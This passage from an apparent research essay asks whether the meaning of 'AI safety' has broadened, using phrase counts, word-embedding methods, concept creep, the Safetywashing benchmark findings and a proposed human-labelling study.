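A classifier's instructions fix the definition of "AI safety" in advance, as Silva and Oduro acknowledge. Suppose every researcher who studies biased hiring programs started calling the work "AI safety" next year. A classifier that separates safety from ethics would still put their papers under ethics, so the safety count would not change. A classifier with a broad definition, such as ETO's, would also miss the change, because it would have counted many of those papers as safety anyway.

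A phrase count would rise sharply in this case, but it would also do so if research on extinction grew rapidly. A count can also be similar in two periods even though the meaning has changed. Wilfley and colleagues found that OpenAI's web articles used the word "policy" 143 times in 2017, 10 times in 2020 and 122 times in 2024. In 2017 the word mostly came from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions, as in "policy gradient". By 2023 and 2024 it often appeared in phrases such as "usage policy" and "policy proposals". A chart of the counts would show the dip and recovery but not the change in meaning.

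### Four processes that raise the counts

The term "AI safety" could become more common for at least four reasons: growth in AI research overall, more work on safety in the narrow sense, the relabelling of old topics as safety, and the use of the term for new topics. A hypothetical conference shows how these can combine. In this example, loss of control represents the narrow sense of the term, and the other two named topics represent the broad sense.

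| Topic | Papers, year 1 | Of these, use "AI safety" | Papers, year 2 | Of these, use "AI safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10 | 6 | 30 | 18 |
| Robustness of image models | 100 | 4 | 200 | 40 |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | 0 | 0 | 20 | 14 |
| Everything else | 890 | 0 | 1,750 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 72 |

The phrase is seven times as common in year 2. Narrow uses have tripled, but the narrow share has fallen from 60% to 25%. The 62 additional uses break down like this:

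| Process | Additional uses | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| More AI research overall | 10 | Topics gain papers, but their shares of all papers stay the same |
| More narrow work | 6 | Narrow research takes a larger share of all papers, including papers that never use the phrase |
| Old topics relabelled as safety | 32 | A larger fraction of the papers on an existing topic use the phrase |
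| New topics added | 14 | The phrase appears in papers on a topic that hardly existed before |

If the conference had only doubled in size, the 10 uses of the phrase would have become 20. Research on loss of control tripled, which added 6 more uses. Robustness papers doubled, but the share using the phrase rose from 4% to 20%, so they had 40 uses instead of the 8 expected from growth alone.

General growth leaves the narrow share unchanged, and extra narrow work raises it. Relabelling and new topics lower it in this example because the relabelled topic and the new topic are both broad. A narrow new topic, such as testing whether a language model could help someone make a pathogen, would raise the share.

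The existing studies cover the first two rows reasonably well. Counts of papers as a share of all papers rule out general growth as the whole explanation, and the conference studies found more research that meets a narrow definition. For the other two rows, someone would have to follow a fixed topic over time and record how often its papers use the phrase. Complaints about the term tend to mix the processes in these two rows. Albergotti, for example, listed both algorithmic bias and image generators that aren't diverse among the concerns that "AI safety" had come to cover. Algorithmic bias was an established research topic long before image generators became popular, but the diversity of their images could hardly have been.

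Silva and Oduro's data on race come closest to a test of relabelling because they record the vocabulary each abstract used for the harm it described. About 79 of the race-focused papers study language models or other generative systems, and the yearly number rose from 1 in 2020 to 37 in 2025. Of these papers, 76 describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of ethics. Research on racial harm in generative AI therefore grew quickly at these conferences without taking on the language of safety. The evidence is limited because the count of 79 comes from an approximate keyword match, and a language model judged the vocabulary without looking specifically for the phrase "AI safety".

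The switch to "AI alignment" that David Krueger describes has the opposite effect. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he recalls a researcher telling him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and says the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier. If such a switch had left only 6 of the 30 papers on loss of control in year 2 using "AI safety", the narrow share would have fallen to 10% even though narrow research had tripled.

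### Tracking meaning through neighbouring words

Linguists can track a word's meaning without reading every use of it. They rely on the idea that words with similar meanings appear in similar company. A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that summarises the words found near a given word. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, used embeddings to compare meanings across two centuries of books, as follows:

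1. They divided the texts into decades and built a separate set of vectors for each decade, using the four words on either side of each word.
2. They rotated each set to line up with the next. Without this step the vectors are not comparable, because the directions in each set are arbitrary.
3. They measured how far a word had moved with the cosine distance between its earlier and later vectors. This distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.
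4. They examined which words were its nearest neighbours in each period.

The method recovers well-known changes in meaning. "Gay" moved away from "happy" and "showy" and towards "homosexual" and "lesbian", while "broadcast" moved from "scatter" and "seed" to "transmit" and "radio". On 28 such shifts, the best method for large corpora got every direction right when trained on 850 billion words, and 89% of the shifts were statistically significant. When trained on a cleaner corpus of 410 million words, it got 87.5% of the directions right, and only half the shifts were significant.

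"AI safety" would be a hard case because it is so rare. When Hamilton and colleagues searched for the words that had changed most, they considered only those that appeared more than once per 100,000 words. Azmi and colleagues' records amount to about one in 8,500 AI publications. If an abstract has 200 words and each record contains the phrase once, that is one use in 1.7 million words, about 17 times rarer than Hamilton and colleagues' cutoff. *DHPLT* (2026), a collection of web texts in many languages for studying such changes, has the same problem with a far more common term. Its model for 2011–2015 has no vector for the Russian abbreviation for "AI", which was too rare in those texts.

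A change in the contexts where a term appears can also look like a change in its meaning. Hamilton and colleagues measured a large shift in "male" during the twentieth century, but they judged that its meaning had not changed and that people had begun to use it in discussions of gender equality. The same could easily happen with "AI safety". Since ChatGPT appeared, the phrase has probably occurred more often near terms such as "chatbot" and "language model", even where the writer still means preventing catastrophe.

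A change in the mix of texts can also look like dilution. In *DHPLT*, the nearest neighbours of "AI" in English were words such as "multiplayer", "NPCs" (computer-controlled characters) and "RPG" in 2011–2015, "chatbots" and "robotics" in 2020–2021, and "generative" and "ChatGPT" from 2024. The early neighbours come from video games, where "AI" usually means the program that controls a character. People still use the gaming sense, but other uses now far outnumber it. This is what dilution means, though a collection with fewer gaming pages would produce the same pattern. Hamilton and colleagues had the same problem with Google's collection of books of all kinds, where scientific terms dominated the list of most-changed words because the selection of books had changed.

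Training itself can create false shifts, since some methods involve chance and can produce different vectors from the same text. *Word Embeddings* (2020) therefore averages several sets of vectors before looking for changes in meaning.

General laws of semantic change don't settle whether the term has been diluted either. Hamilton and colleagues proposed that frequent words change more slowly, and that words with several senses change faster than equally frequent words with fewer. "AI safety" has become more frequent and has at least two senses, so the first law implies slower change and the second implies faster change. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), a survey of the field, reports that later researchers questioned some of the proposed laws and that the existence of such laws was still debated.

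These obstacles don't rule the method out. *Semantic coordinates analysis reveals language changes in the AI field* (2020) detected shifts in the vocabulary of AI research from only ten years of preprints. But the method normally gives a word one vector per period, which blends all its senses. The vector for "AI safety" might drift from "superintelligence" towards "bias" as the share of uses in the narrow sense fell, but the distance it moved would not show whether that share was now 50% or 20%.

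### Concept creep

Psychologists have studied a question much closer to the complaint about dilution. In 2016 Nick Haslam argued that psychology's concepts of harm had gradually broadened, a process he called concept creep. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* uses bullying to illustrate the two forms this takes. In the 1970s, bullying meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a less powerful child. The concept crept horizontally when it came to include different kinds of behaviour, such as mistreatment at work or on social media. It crept vertically when it came to include milder cases, such as aggression that happens only once.

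*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) describes a study of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018. "Addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma" all became relatively more frequent, but only some of the concepts became broader. "Addiction", for example, became less closely associated with substances and more with behaviour such as gaming. Frequency and breadth therefore need to be measured separately, because a rise in one does not establish a rise in the other.

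*A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) proposes measuring changes in meaning on three scales. Horizontal creep is a change in breadth, and vertical creep is a change in intensity. One way to measure breadth is to turn every sentence containing the word into a vector and average the distances between pairs of vectors, which gives a larger number when the word's uses are more varied.

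But greater breadth isn't the same as dilution. Suppose that all narrow uses of "AI safety" have one vector, all broad uses have another, and the distance between the two is 1. If p is the narrow share, the average distance between two uses picked at random is 2 × p × (1 − p), the probability that they differ in sense. Breadth is therefore largest when the two senses are equally common. In the invented conference, where the narrow share fell from 60% to 25%, breadth would fall from 0.48 to 0.38, and the term would seem to have become more uniform. Real broad uses differ a great deal from one another, which would push breadth up. Either way, a researcher would need to know the sense of each use to interpret the result.

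The paper by Fearnley and Habli seems to be the only work that applies concept creep to AI safety, and it has no corpus count. In their terms, the spread to injustice and extinction is horizontal creep, and the spread to emotional wellbeing is vertical. Their comparison with safety engineering is only partly a comparison over time, because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, they are also considering differences between safety in general and AI safety in particular. They show that AI researchers and engineers use "safety" differently, but not that AI researchers once used it as engineers do.

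*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) similarly notes that some AI communities define safety as preventing accidents and others as aligning systems with human values, and that these definitions may contradict the one used in safety engineering. This too is a difference between communities, and it could have existed for as long as the communities have.

Psychologists can also measure how broadly people understand a concept by asking them directly. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* presents such a measure of individuals' concepts of harm. In a similar questionnaire, researchers could mark which of 20 projects they would call AI safety. Repeating it every few years would show future changes, but not what people meant by the term in 2015.

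### What "Safetywashing" shows about the label

*Safetywashing* (2024) offers a different kind of evidence, about what gets labelled "safety". Ren, Basart and colleagues examined benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Across dozens of models, they calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed the models' general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with both general capabilities and the amount of computing used in training.

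If models rank in nearly the same order on a safety benchmark as on general tests, the benchmark adds little information. A company could train a larger model, get a higher "safety" score, and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and propose restricting "AI safety" to research goals that can be distinguished empirically from general improvements in capability.

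Silva and Oduro cite the study as a reason for keeping ordinary reliability research out of their safety class, so it helped shape one of the narrow counts. Fearnley and Habli cite it as a warning about treating safety and other desirable properties as the same thing.

The results show that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures, but they don't show that anyone set out to mislead. A benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities can still be relevant to safety. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes in a hospital, they are safer in the broad sense, even if nobody did separate safety work. Ren and colleagues' definition excludes such gains because it covers only what safety research adds.

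The correlation between a benchmark's scores and general capability doesn't show whether its creators used "safety" in the narrow or the broad sense. A test of whether a model knows how to make a biological weapon belongs to the narrow sense, but its results may well follow general knowledge closely. A test for racial stereotypes belongs to the broad sense and might not follow capability at all.

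The finding describes a set of benchmarks as they stood in 2024, so it doesn't show whether people used the label more strictly in 2018. Someone could test that by grouping benchmarks by release year and running the same models on all of them. If scores on the newer ones correlated more strongly with general capabilities, that would suggest that researchers had come to use the label more loosely, but it wouldn't measure the narrow share.

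### A study that could measure the narrow share

A direct study would have people read a sample of uses of "AI safety" and sort them by meaning. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review, did something similar for "alignment", a related term, by sorting papers according to what they meant by it. In 32 of them, alignment meant keeping a model within safety constraints, for example by making it refuse harmful requests even when users try to trick it. These papers also used "safety" to cover contested social topics such as bias. The grouping does not measure change over time, but it shows that readers can sort papers by meaning as well as by topic.

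For "AI safety", the work could proceed in six steps:

1. **Choose the sources.** Papers, news articles, company documents and posts on the field's online forums should stay separate, because the term may have changed in one and not in another.
2. **Draw random samples.** Each source could supply 200 uses from each of five periods: 2015–2018, 2019–2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Where a period has fewer than 200, as Scopus does in the early years, the study should include them all. Reprinted agency reports should count once.
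3. **Hide the date.** The readers should see the surrounding paragraphs without the year, the author or the publisher. Model names such as "GPT-5" should go too, because they reveal the period.
4. **Label the sense.** Two people, ideally one from each side of the argument, should independently mark each use as narrow, broad, both or unclear. They should record separately how a text defines the term and what it emphasises, since the two can differ.
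5. **Report the agreement.** Cohen's kappa for each source and period would show whether the labels were equally reliable throughout.
6. **Calculate the narrow share.** Uses marked "both" should appear separately so that readers can count them either way.

Taking 200 uses from each of four sources in each of five periods would give up to 4,000 uses. At two minutes per use, the two readers would need about 270 hours in total. With 200 uses, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A difference between two periods would have to be about 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the study could detect only large changes.

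Unclear uses could matter more than sampling error. Suppose 80 of 200 uses are narrow, 70 are broad and 50 are unclear, for instance because they only name an institute. Narrow uses make up 53% of those that readers could classify, but they would make up 40% of all 200 if every unclear use were broad and 65% if every unclear use were narrow. Institutes with "AI Safety" in their names only appeared in large numbers from 2023, so the later periods would probably have wider ranges than the earlier ones.

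The readers should rely on each article's text and ignore its tags. Wilfley and colleagues found that only seven of the 52 research articles OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety" by July 2025 used a form of the word "ethics" in the body.

A language model could then label many more uses, if the researchers checked its labels against the human labels in every period. A model that often mistook older narrow uses for broad ones would hide dilution or even make the term seem to have narrowed.

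Silva and Oduro's data would allow an easier first test, once they release the labels as planned. Someone could search the 69,290 abstracts for "AI safety" and check what fraction of the matching papers fell into each class in each year. The class describes a paper's main topic, which may differ from what its authors meant by the phrase. Because classifiers often disagree about what counts as safety, it would also be wise to repeat the test with a second set of labels made under a broader definition.

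If the narrow share had fallen, a sample of narrow papers that do not contain the phrase "AI safety" would help explain why. If researchers had switched to "alignment", the phrase would have become rarer in work on loss of control. If others had taken up the term, it would be as common in that work as before, and the growth in its use would be in papers on bias, robustness or chatbots for children.
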